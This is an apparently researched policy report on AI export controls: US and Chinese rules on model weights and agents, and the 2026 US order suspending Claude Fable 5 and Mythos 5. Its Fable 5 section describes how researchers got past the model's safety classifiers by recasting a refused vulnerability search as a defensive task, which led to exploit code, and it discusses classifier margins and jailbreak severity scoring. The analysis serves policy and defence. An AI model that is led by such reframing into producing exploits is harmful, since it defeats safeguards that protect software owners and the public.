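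That works best when a seller has a contract and can ask questions. It cannot work for a free tool that anyone can download, and published tools remain outside the EAR. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 raise the same difficulty because their hacking abilities are as useful to defenders as to attackers. A similar exception for such models would require the provider to know a lot about each customer.

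Lawyers disagreed with BIS about how much ACE would help. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) said the exception depended so much on the facts of each case that it would be useful for only a narrow set of exports. BIS estimated that about 1,010 shipments a year under the new entries for intrusion tools could use the exception and only 50 would need a license application. It expected 170 new applications a year for the rule as a whole, far fewer than Google alone had feared under the 2015 draft. But BIS had no sales figures for intrusion tools, so it extrapolated from general statistics on technology exports.

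## Model weights on control lists: the US rule of 2025 and China's draft of 2026

Unlike its controls on hacking tools, BIS's control on AI models used a measurable technical property, the number of arithmetic operations in a model's training. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 restricted exports of the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but the government never enforced it. In October 2026 China published a draft with the same threshold and two further tests, one for a model's size and one for its rank among the world's best. Chinese companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day the draft came out.

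### The American entry for weights

BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* on January 15, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also created an entry on the Commerce Control List, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The summary in *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), a translation of the rule by the Chinese government institute 赛迪智库, describes these as dual-use models. The E in 4E091 means that BIS classified weights as technology, as it does production drawings, and not as software.

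The threshold of 10^26 operations was high for its time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models then available, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, or about 38% of the threshold.

BIS did not control weights that a developer had published, because it judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks for the time being. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if training the closed model had taken more than 10^26 operations. The effective threshold could therefore rise without a new rule.

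Under the Diffusion Rule, an American company that had trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations would have needed a license to send the weights to most countries. That requirement would have ended if any other company, including a Chinese one, had published the weights of a more powerful model, because a foreign government could then simply download the better model. Philip Karn had lost with a version of this argument in the 1990s, but the Diffusion Rule made it part of the control itself.

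The license requirement applied worldwide, but an exception let developers send weights to companies based in 18 close allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. Officials would normally have refused license applications for other recipients. The requirement also covered some weights trained abroad on advanced chips made with American technology. BIS exempted deemed exports, so an American laboratory could let a foreign engineer on its staff work with the weights without a license.

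The rule controlled only the weights and did not mention API access, so a developer could have kept selling a model's answers in countries where it could not send the weights.

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) not to enforce it. The text stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) removed it. Since nobody had to apply for a license under 4E091, the control can be judged only on its design.

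### China's Announcement No. 48

China controls exports of know-how through a catalogue of prohibited and restricted technologies. Companies cannot export prohibited technologies, and they need a license to export restricted ones. The catalogue is separate from China's lists of military products and dual-use items and includes technologies whose value is mainly commercial.

On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed 40 additions to the country's export control list. Of these, 23 concern artificial intelligence, covering models, agents, computing clusters and information processing (商务部, 2026, Announcement No. 48). The others concern medicine and solar panels. The public could comment until November 15.

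TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) reports that the ministry had been consulting AI and chip companies about such controls since at least July. Two lawyers who joined the discussions said officials kept adjusting some of the AI entries as the industry advanced, according to *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from the state media account 玉渊谭天.

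The draft would restrict the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests, as a Chinese magazine analysis by 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, reports:

1. Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights.
3. Its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The draft would also control some models because of their training data, regardless of model size. It would prohibit exports of models that were trained on China's "core data" and provide services. Core data is a legal category for data that bear on national security and the foundations of the economy. The draft would restrict exports of models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category.

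Agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps, have entries of their own. An agent technology would be restricted if it met any one of these descriptions:

- It can break a task into a chain of at least 20 smaller tasks, with 80 percent accuracy in dividing the work and 90 percent success on the parts.
- It can run at least 60 agents together, with 85 percent consistency, in no more than twice the time a single agent takes.
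- It can use at least 200 outside tools, choosing the right one 90 percent of the time and succeeding 90 percent of the time when a task needs three or more.

China's draft would ban exports of such an agent if it mainly served defense, critical infrastructure or core government work. Under the American test for munitions, by contrast, the intended use after export does not by itself determine whether an item is a munition.

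The agent thresholds, like a thermal camera's recognition range, describe what the product can do. But the Munitions List also specifies the size of the tank that a camera must recognize. An agent's success rate means little unless the tasks are specified too, because an agent that completes 90 percent of the steps in booking a trip may complete far fewer in repairing a large program.

Two of the draft's entries deal with hacking. One would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and mutate it, meaning change its form, which can help it get past antivirus software. The other would only restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities. In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a ministry spokesperson justified the ban by saying that attackers could use such tools against critical infrastructure and government systems.

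The Chinese draft distinguishes finding software flaws from producing malicious code that keeps changing its form, whereas the American rule on hacking tools is based on the user. Defenders need to find flaws in their own software but rarely need such code, so the Chinese division is sensible for specialized tools. A general-purpose coding model may be able to do both, and the effect of the entries depends heavily on whether officials apply them to such models.

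### Access, installation and publication

The American rule did not mention API access, but the Chinese ministry addressed it directly. Its spokesperson said the question is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, describes how the ministry would apply this test to common business practices.

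| What the Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access to a restricted model through an API, an app, a website or subscription software | Not an export of the model's technology |
| Lets customers run a lightweight version on their own devices | Not an export of the model's technology |
| Installs a restricted model on servers abroad | Export; needs a license |
| Installs it on the company's own cloud abroad | Export; can qualify for an automatic license |
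| Publishes restricted technology as open source | Export; automatic license |
| Has already published the technology | Outside the controls |

Installing a model on a foreign server means copying its weights there, so China's draft covers weights as well as the know-how for making them. A customer in Brazil could keep using a restricted Chinese model over the internet, but the developer would need a license to install it in that customer's data center. BIS went much further in June 2026 and required a license before any foreign person could use two hosted American models.

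Open-weight models get the most lenient treatment, even though nobody can recall them once they are released. A company releasing one should get an automatic license almost immediately after filing, while a developer that wants to install closed weights for a single foreign customer must file an ordinary application. The 2015 American draft on hacking tools had a similar imbalance.

The imbalance makes more sense if the ministry's purpose is partly commercial. Giving weights away spreads Chinese technology under the company's own name, while selling unpublished technology to a foreign rival transfers an advantage that China would otherwise keep. The spokesperson, however, cited safety and support for open development.

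The US Diffusion Rule divided countries into allies and others. China's ministry said its draft targeted no particular country, but it also promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China supports. The destination would therefore still matter under the Chinese draft, but less than under the American rule.

### The registration duty

Announcement No. 48 contains one binding measure. From October 16 until the revised catalogue takes effect, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register on the commerce ministry's website. The duty also covers exports that a company had started but not finished. It applies when a company:

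- transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by assigning a patent
- authorizes someone abroad to use technology held in China
- comes under a foreign owner or controller, if it owns such technology
- does anything else for which the ministry has specifically required registration

Before the export, the company has to report the recipient, the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected price. The announcement does not describe a decision to approve or refuse the export. The ministry said it wanted to learn how much demand there is for such exports and to guard against risks. It could also use the reports to estimate how many license applications the final rule would bring.

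By October 22 two leading developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had registered and then completed open-source releases and foreign licensing deals, according to the state media outlet 玉渊谭天. Their experience suggests that the duty to register is light for companies that publish their work, but the evidence is limited because it comes from state media only a week into the program.

The trigger for a change of owner matches a recent dispute. The developers of Manus, an AI agent that became popular in early 2025, moved their headquarters and main staff from China to Singapore that summer. In December Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. In April 2026 Chinese authorities used their powers over foreign investment to order the parties to cancel the deal, and in August Manus confirmed that it was independent again. 荣 sees the case as an important reason for the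 new controls. With a list of technologies, a company can know before signing a deal that it needs permission.

### Two invented models

Both governments chose 10^26 operations, and a developer can estimate its own total with a short formula. A language model learns from tokens, which are pieces of text, often parts of words. For each token, every parameter in use takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. So:

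training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The word "active" matters because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. They divide much of the network into parts called experts and send each token to a few of them. A "dense" model uses all its parameters for every token.

Alder and Birch are two hypothetical closed models. Alder has 2 trillion parameters but uses only 100 billion of them for each token. Birch is dense and has 400 billion.

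| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 2 trillion | 400 billion |
| Active parameters | 100 billion | 400 billion |
| Training tokens | 30 trillion | 50 trillion |
| Calculation | 6 × 10^11 × (3 × 10^13) | 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) |
| Training operations | 1.8 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| At least 10^26 operations? | No | Yes |
| At least 2 trillion parameters? | Yes | No |

China's draft would restrict both models, Alder for its size and Birch for its training. The American rule would not have covered Alder, but it would have covered Birch unless someone had published a more powerful model.

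Training Alder took less than a sixth of the computation used to train Birch, and Alder would need about 167 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations. Birch is probably the more capable of the two if their data and methods are equally good, but the size test doesn't reflect that difference. The size test is easier to check, because an inspector who has the weights can count the parameters but would need the developer's training records to check the number of operations.

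Either developer could also stay just under a threshold. If Birch's developer stopped training after 41 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.8 × 10^25 operations and the model would be almost as good. Alder's developer could remove a few of the model's experts. The formula leaves out later stages of training, such as practice on problems with checkable answers, so a developer near the computation threshold would have to add those separately. A small model trained on a larger model's answers can gain some of the larger model's abilities with far less computation, and would stay well below both thresholds.

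These weaknesses come from measuring how a developer built a model instead of what the model can do. China's third test, a place in the world's top ten, comes closer to measuring ability and could catch a small, efficient model that the other two miss. But a developer can calculate a model's operations and parameters from its own records before release, while the model's rank depends on competitors and on who does the ranking. A model ranked ninth in October could be twelfth by December without changing. The American exemption for models weaker than the best open-weight one had the same problem.

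Several Chinese models meet the size test. Kimi K3, released in July 2026 by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and was then the largest open-weight model in the world, according to 科技日报's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026). Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 also exceed 2 trillion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, does not meet the size test but ranks in the top ten. Of these four, only ERNIE 5.0 has no published version, so the draft would affect it most. For the other three, the exclusion for published technology matters more than any threshold.

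### What controls can do after publication

Neither government tried to restrict weights that people could already download. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, which are stages that users of a technology cannot easily avoid.

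Computing power is an obvious candidate for control, because anyone who has a copy of the weights still needs chips to run them. At one byte per parameter, Alder's weights would take up 2 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory can hold. The November 2026 rule that removed 4E091 requires licenses for advanced chips going to foreign data centers that sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS cited both training and running advanced models as reasons for the rule.

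But running a model takes far less computation than training it, which is a serious problem for this approach. Producing one token takes about two operations for each active parameter, or about 2 × 10^11 for Alder. Generating a billion tokens, enough for thousands of long documents or a great many attempts to write working exploits, would take about 2 × 10^20 operations, one 90,000th of what Alder's training took. Chip controls can make it expensive to offer a published model to millions of people or to train its successor. But they are unlikely to stop a small group from running the model on a few rented machines, and such a group could do much of the damage that officials fear from hacking.

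The United States could also require a license before a model's weights are published, and so before copies spread, but it could impose this only on developers within its reach. Kimi K3's developer is in Beijing, and China's draft offers automatic licenses for open-source releases. An American requirement might therefore delay American open-weight models while leaving foreigners free to download a Chinese one. It would do the most good if the American model were well ahead of everything already published. BIS used the same comparison in the Diffusion Rule.

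### Free speech and a license for weights

Requiring a license to publish weights would also bring back the constitutional question from the encryption cases. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway.

Bernstein's case suggests three such protections: clear limits on officials' discretion, a firm deadline and a route to court. For model weights, clear limits would favor a fixed number such as 10^26 operations over a phrase like "inconsistent with national security". The draft's top-ten test would be less clear than a fixed number, since a developer could not be sure in advance whether it needed permission. The other two protections would require officials to decide within a set time and to defend a refusal before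 a judge.

The government has a practical reason to add these protections before the courts settle the question. If judges later decided that publishing weights is a form of speech, they might strike down a licensing system that lacked the protections, perhaps after companies had spent years complying with it. If they decided that weights are purely functional, as the Third Circuit thought some gun files might be, the government would have given up some speed and secrecy by adding the protections, but the licensing system would survive.

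A deadline protects an applicant only if missing it has a consequence. If the applicant may publish once the deadline passes, an overworked agency could allow the release of a dangerous model, which nobody could reverse. The Fifth Circuit worried about the same kind of harm in the gun-file case. Judges would also have to weigh classified tests of a model's abilities, some of which might show an applicant how to bring out the dangerous behavior.

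A law could partly answer this objection by requiring the government to go to court when the deadline passes. The weights would stay private until a judge ruled, and the government would have to justify keeping them private. The developer would still lose time, and an open-weight model can lose most of its value in a few months if a competitor publishes a better one. The issue hardly arises for a model sold only through an API, because its developer does not want to publish the weights.

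## The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later the US Commerce Department required a license before any foreign person could use either model, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Officials acted after researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said its later tests showed that weaker models that had stayed available could do what the researchers had demonstrated.

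### One model in two products

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to members of Project Glasswing. These members are organizations that use Anthropic's strongest models to find and fix flaws in important software.

The main safeguards in Fable 5 are safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and large-scale attempts to train a rival model on Claude's answers. At launch they triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

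Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests by how much they help attackers compared with defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; writing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, block a large share as a precaution |
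| Benign | Debugging; fixing known flaws; analyzing logs | Allow, with some false alarms |

Penetration testing can be legitimate, but Anthropic planned to block it in Fable 5 until the company had better ways to give access only to trustworthy users.

The classifiers block some low-risk and benign requests, which Anthropic calls a "safety margin". A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers may unlock only these requests and nothing dangerous. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and on launch day security workers joked about the basic tasks the model refused.

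Anthropic did not claim that the safeguards were perfect. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks. But the UK government's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a short test. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the institute built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer, multi-step work within days.

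### From release to return

| Date (Eastern Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak |
| June 12, about 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's letter |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
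| June 26 | The department lets selected organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers had already told Anthropic about the jailbreak when Jassy mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. The officials referred him to Bessent, whom he told that he also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five more companies contacted the administration that evening and the next morning. The report of a 90-minute deadline comes from a source at Anthropic, who told Axios that officials described a "national security threat" without giving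 details.

The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced that it would disable both models for all customers and leave its other models running. Lawyers dispute whether export control law applies to hosted models.

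Lutnick's letter of June 26 allowed the organizations on an attached list to use Mythos 5, and extended access to their foreign employees and Anthropic's. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed offline for another five days. The government could vet a hundred known organizations, but not Fable 5's users.

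### What the Amazon researchers demonstrated

Katie Moussouris, a security expert who helped renegotiate the Wassenaar controls on hacking tools, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers tested Fable 5 on open-source programs with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems, so the researchers presented the work as an ordinary defensive task. The model then identified several flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

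Moussouris describes the resulting code as scripts for testing repairs, which the researchers got only after several manual steps. Anthropic calls it a demonstration of an exploit. Both descriptions can be true, because the surest way to test a repair is often to try the attack it should stop. The researcher with the Taiwanese router needed an exploit for a similar reason.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Many less capable models found the same flaws, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The company tried the exploit demonstration on eight models, and all eight reproduced it:

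- Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8
- GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5
- Kimi K2.7

Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but anyone with the report and access to the other models could repeat the test. Moussouris had reached a similar conclusion two weeks earlier. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter against the order, but the letter is weaker evidence about the jailbreak because Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the report.

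The tests show that Fable 5 gave the researchers nothing they could not have got elsewhere, but the flaws in the report were easy ones. Anthropic says the underlying model surpasses all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting flaws. Only tests on much harder targets could show whether the same method would unlock that ability.

### The government's account

Lutnick wrote in the June 12 letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dawn. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. The official added that any model at that level would have to go through the administration so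 the government could first strengthen its defenses.

According to a White House official quoted in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), officials also had the National Security Agency check the Amazon findings and felt they had "proof". In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the Commerce Department. S&P Global (2026) reports that other departments did not review the letter before it went out, and Kessler said the law did not require them to.

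Much of the government's case concerns how Anthropic responded to the jailbreak. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the President, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. Another official called the controls a last resort after hours of "begging". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

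In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denies that the company refused to resolve the issue, and the company says the government had explicitly approved the release. But both sides agree that Amodei spent Friday's calls defending the safeguards and arguing that the bypass was narrow. Officials who believed they faced an urgent threat could reasonably have taken that as a refusal. Still, Anthropic could hardly have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes, so the demand to fix or withdraw the model in practice left withdrawal as the only option.

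The administration and Anthropic had also argued about Mythos before Fable 5 existed. The administration had approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them abroad, that would get access to an earlier version. Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before June 9, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. This dispute may explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Amazon's jailbreak bypassed safeguards that Mythos 5 mostly lacked, so it was a poor reason on its own to restrict that model.

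Some critics suspected a political motive. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a security blacklist. Lawfare noted that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated. The earlier arguments over foreign access point to a security motive separate from that dispute, though they do not rule out a political one as well.

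### The new classifier and the commitments

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 percent of cases. The company says the answers in the remaining cases may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong.

Fable 5 now also refuses more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A stricter classifier usually has this effect because attackers send so few of the requests. If 100 of every million coding requests came from attackers, a classifier that caught 99 percent of those and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest would block 99 attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests.

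Blocking a high share of attempts also protects less against someone who keeps trying. If one attempt in 100 gets through and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic therefore keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days so it can look for patterns across many requests and block the accounts responsible.

The company also made several commitments to the government:

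- Officials get early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and can test the safeguards before a broad release.
- Anthropic reports significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and shares its new safeguards for independent testing.
- It provides staff and computing power for joint research.
- It works with the government and other developers on a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

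Lutnick cited similar promises when he lifted the controls. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that he reserved the right to reimpose them if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. On June 30 Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about restoring Mythos 5 to the other Glasswing members, including those abroad, so foreign members kept waiting after the license requirement ended.

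### A scale for jailbreaks

During the dispute, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with its Glasswing partners, who include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four measures and add up the scores to get its level. They may raise the level if they think it understates the danger, but they may not lower it.

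| Measure | Question | The Amazon case |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Nowhere, according to Anthropic's tests |
| Breadth | On how many targets and kinds of task does it work? | Several flaws, but only one exploit demonstration |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Considerable effort, with several manual steps |
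| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker learn the technique? | Hard at first, easier once public accounts described it |

A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0, regardless of the other answers. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon case is CJS-0.

A jailbreak can become less severe over time as existing tools improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before then would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

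Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is sensible, since an attacker gains little from tricking Fable 5 into doing what GPT-5.5 does anyway. But a lot depends on the first measure, and a report of one successful trick on easy code doesn't show what else the technique can do. Before reviewers enter a zero, they should try the technique on tasks that only the strongest models can complete.

Under Anthropic's draft, a developer could also rate a flaw in its own product as harmless, as Anthropic in effect did on June 12. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it and test them on models from across the industry. One of CNAS's four measures is "depth", meaning whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also in long autonomous tasks. Adding depth to Anthropic's scale would be useful, because much of the danger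 from a model of this class comes from its ability to carry out many stages of an attack by itself.

### What the order achieved

The order did not take the demonstrated abilities away from anyone. A foreign intelligence officer who wanted to find the flaws described in Amazon's report could have used GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7 at any time during the shutdown. In a later essay, Luta Security argued that Chinese developers carried on with GPT-5.5 and other models. Meanwhile, the Glasswing members lost their best tool for finding flaws in their own software, most of them for at least two weeks.

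The government got a new classifier, early access to future models and a promise of regular reports. The reversal is therefore as consistent with officials having got what they wanted as with Cody's reading that the restriction was hard to sustain. However, some of these commitments extended old arrangements, since Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, and the classifier blocks a technique that gave attackers no measurable advantage. The order probably had a larger effect on other developers. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they avoid the voluntary pre-release review, which the President had set up ten days before the order.

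Officials also have a good reply to the charge that they overreacted. On June 12 nobody had established the extent of the bypass, and CNAS still considered its severity unresolved two weeks later. Anthropic itself had warned that models of this class could cause serious damage without safeguards. If there was even a small chance that the bypass gave users access to the model's full hacking ability, a short shutdown was safer than leaving the model available, because the government could reverse a shutdown but not an attack on a bank or a power grid.

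The comparison with GPT-5.5 does not refute this reply, because a weaker model with no working safeguards can still be less dangerous than a stronger one with a small gap in its safeguards. GPT-5.5's safeguards were apparently easier to defeat than Fable 5's, since the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours of testing in April, but officials said that only Mythos had crossed their threshold.

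Uncertainty about the bypass justifies a pause of a few days better than one of more than two weeks. Running the report's tasks on other models is quick, and testing the bypass on harder targets should not take much longer. Uncertainty is also a better reason to stop all use of a model than to stop only use by foreigners. An American criminal could have exploited the bypass as easily as a foreign spy, but under the letter the criminal would have kept access if Anthropic had been able to tell American users from foreign ones.

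## Is giving access to a model an export?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the June 2026 order under dual-use law (the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the EAR) rather than munitions law. The munitions rules also control services, such as helping a foreigner use a weapon, whereas the EAR mostly control things that someone can send or reveal. A company that lets people query its model over the internet looks more like a service provider, so the EAR fit API access less well than the munitions rules do.

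For the order to be lawful, three claims had to be true:

1. A model is an item subject to the EAR.
2. Letting a foreign person query the model exports or releases it.
3. The powers that Lutnick cited allow BIS to require a license for every foreign person in the world.

The government can defend the claim about items fairly easily if the item is the model's weights. The claim about queries conflicts with what BIS had told companies since 2009, and neither of the cited powers clearly supports a worldwide requirement.

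### Whether a model is an item

According to Mayer Brown, the June order was the first time Commerce had counted a whole AI model as controlled technology, as distinct from the model's weights or source code. The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick's letter did not name that other item. The EAR's definition mentions "models", but it has done so since at least 1996, long before anyone sold access to an AI model.

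Weights are an easier case. BIS classified them as technology in the Diffusion Rule, and even an unlisted item is normally subject to the EAR. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) considers them the clearest fit for export control. But he notes that the weights of a model sold through an API never leave the developer's servers, so a control on weights would not affect ordinary users.

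Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could have claimed the exclusion for published technology and software. The eCFR definition of publication includes subscriptions that anyone may buy, as long as buyers are free to pass the material on. Anthropic sold subscriptions to Fable 5 but kept the weights private, so the exclusion does not seem to apply. However, if the government maintains that every query transfers the model, a subscription open to the public looks more like publication. This argument would not help with Mythos 5, which only selected organizations could use.

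### What BIS had told cloud companies

According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, the letter covered sending the model out of the United States, moving it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreign person in the United States. Copying the weights to a server in Frankfurt would clearly be an export. A customer in Frankfurt who types a question receives an answer but not the weights, so the government had to treat access as a release.

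Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), a release can take place in a written exchange. A chat with a model is a written exchange, but it is a release only if it conveys controlled technology or source code. An answer about a rental contract conveys nothing about the weights that produced it. When BIS adopted this definition, it explained in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release because such access reveals nothing. It also confirmed that the EAR do not control services as such, apart from two narrow exceptions.

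BIS had already applied similar reasoning to cloud computing in three advisory opinions, which are letters answering a company's question about the rules.

| Date | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| January 2009 | Does a company export anything by renting out computing power? | No, unless it also sends the customer controlled software or technology |
| January 2011 | Does a cloud company need licenses for foreign network administrators who may see customers' controlled data? | No, because the cloud company is not the exporter |
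| November 2014 | Is it an export if a foreign customer uses software on a US server without downloading it? | It is not an export of software, though there may be an export of technology |

In the first opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) added that a provider did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. In 2026, Anthropic had to shut down two models because it could not check its customers' nationality.

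The closest precedent is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). A company had asked about encryption software that was on the Commerce Control List and customers that included foreign governments. The bureau still found no export of software, because customers sent data to the server and got processed data back, as Fable 5 customers do.

The government could answer that these opinions depended on their specific facts. In the 2009 opinion, the customer chose the program and the provider could not see what it did. Anthropic supplies the model and screens the requests, and an answer may contain know-how that the customer lacked. A model that explains how to do something resembles a consultant more than a rented computer, and the 2009 opinion warned that consulting or unpublished instructions would be subject to the EAR if a provider supplied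 them to help customers use its service.

That is a good reason to control some answers, but it doesn't make every answer a release of the model. BIS may also change its interpretation, but companies had built their businesses on the old one. DeButts (2014) described the third opinion as completing the account of how providers could serve foreign customers without export licenses. All three opinions were still on BIS's website when Mayer Brown wrote about the order on June 30, 2026.

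### Distillation and passwords

The government's best argument for treating access as a release is that access allows distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. Anthropic has often warned that foreign developers such as DeepSeek extract Claude's abilities this way. If a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it questions, a rule that protects only the weights leaves a large gap.

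Harvard Law Review's answer relies on how the EAR treats object code, the form of a program that computers run. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) excludes object code from the deemed-export rule, even though engineers can sometimes, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from it. An American company can therefore give a foreign colleague in the United States a complete working program without this counting as an export, and an API customer gets less than that. The comparison is weaker for customers abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an ordinary export. Even then, the program itself crosses the border, while a hosted model does not.

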